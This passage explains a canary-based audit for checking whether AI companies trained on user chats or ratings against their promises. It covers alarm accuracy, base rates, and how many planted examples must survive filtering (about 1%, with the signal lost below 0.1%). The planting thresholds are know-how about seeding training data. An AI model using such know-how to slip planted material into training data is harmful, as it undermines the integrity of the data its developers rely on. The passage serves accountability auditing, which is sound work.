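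A positive result would still be weak evidence against any particular company. In the experiment, half the models were guilty, and 87% of the alarms on the first task were correct. If only one company in 20 broke its promise, only about a quarter of the alarms would be correct. The detection rate hardly fell when the researchers allowed fewer false alarms. But each task had only 50 innocent models, so a single false alarm is a rate of 2%, and the experiment provides little evidence about lower rates.

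The researchers also used the innocent models to set the threshold for a suspicious score, but a real auditor wouldn't have 50 innocent versions of a model like ChatGPT. The auditor might get a rough substitute by testing markers they had never uploaded, because the model should show no preference for those.

For the method to work, enough planted examples must survive the company's filtering. A determined auditor could plant 310 examples, which is 1% of InstructGPT's 31,000 prompts. For the 400,000 comparisons in the invented case, 1% is 4,000. The signal disappeared when planted examples made up less than 0.1% of the data. The auditor also needs the probabilities behind the model's answers, which only some services provide. Without them, the auditor would have to ask the same questions many more times and count the signatures.

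Buckmaster could not have used canaries after training, because the markers have to be in the documents beforehand. One person's drafts would also be far too small a share of the data for the test to work, and the test can't identify which documents a company used.

The auditor also has to choose the service carefully, because the method depends on ratings. At OpenAI, a rating can override a user's opt-out, so a positive result from an ordinary ChatGPT account might not be evidence of anything improper. Anthropic's promise to leave raw Google Drive content out of rated chats would be a better target. An evaluator inside Anthropic could check the same promise by looking at which fields the company copies into its training data. A canary could then show whether those records match what the model learned.
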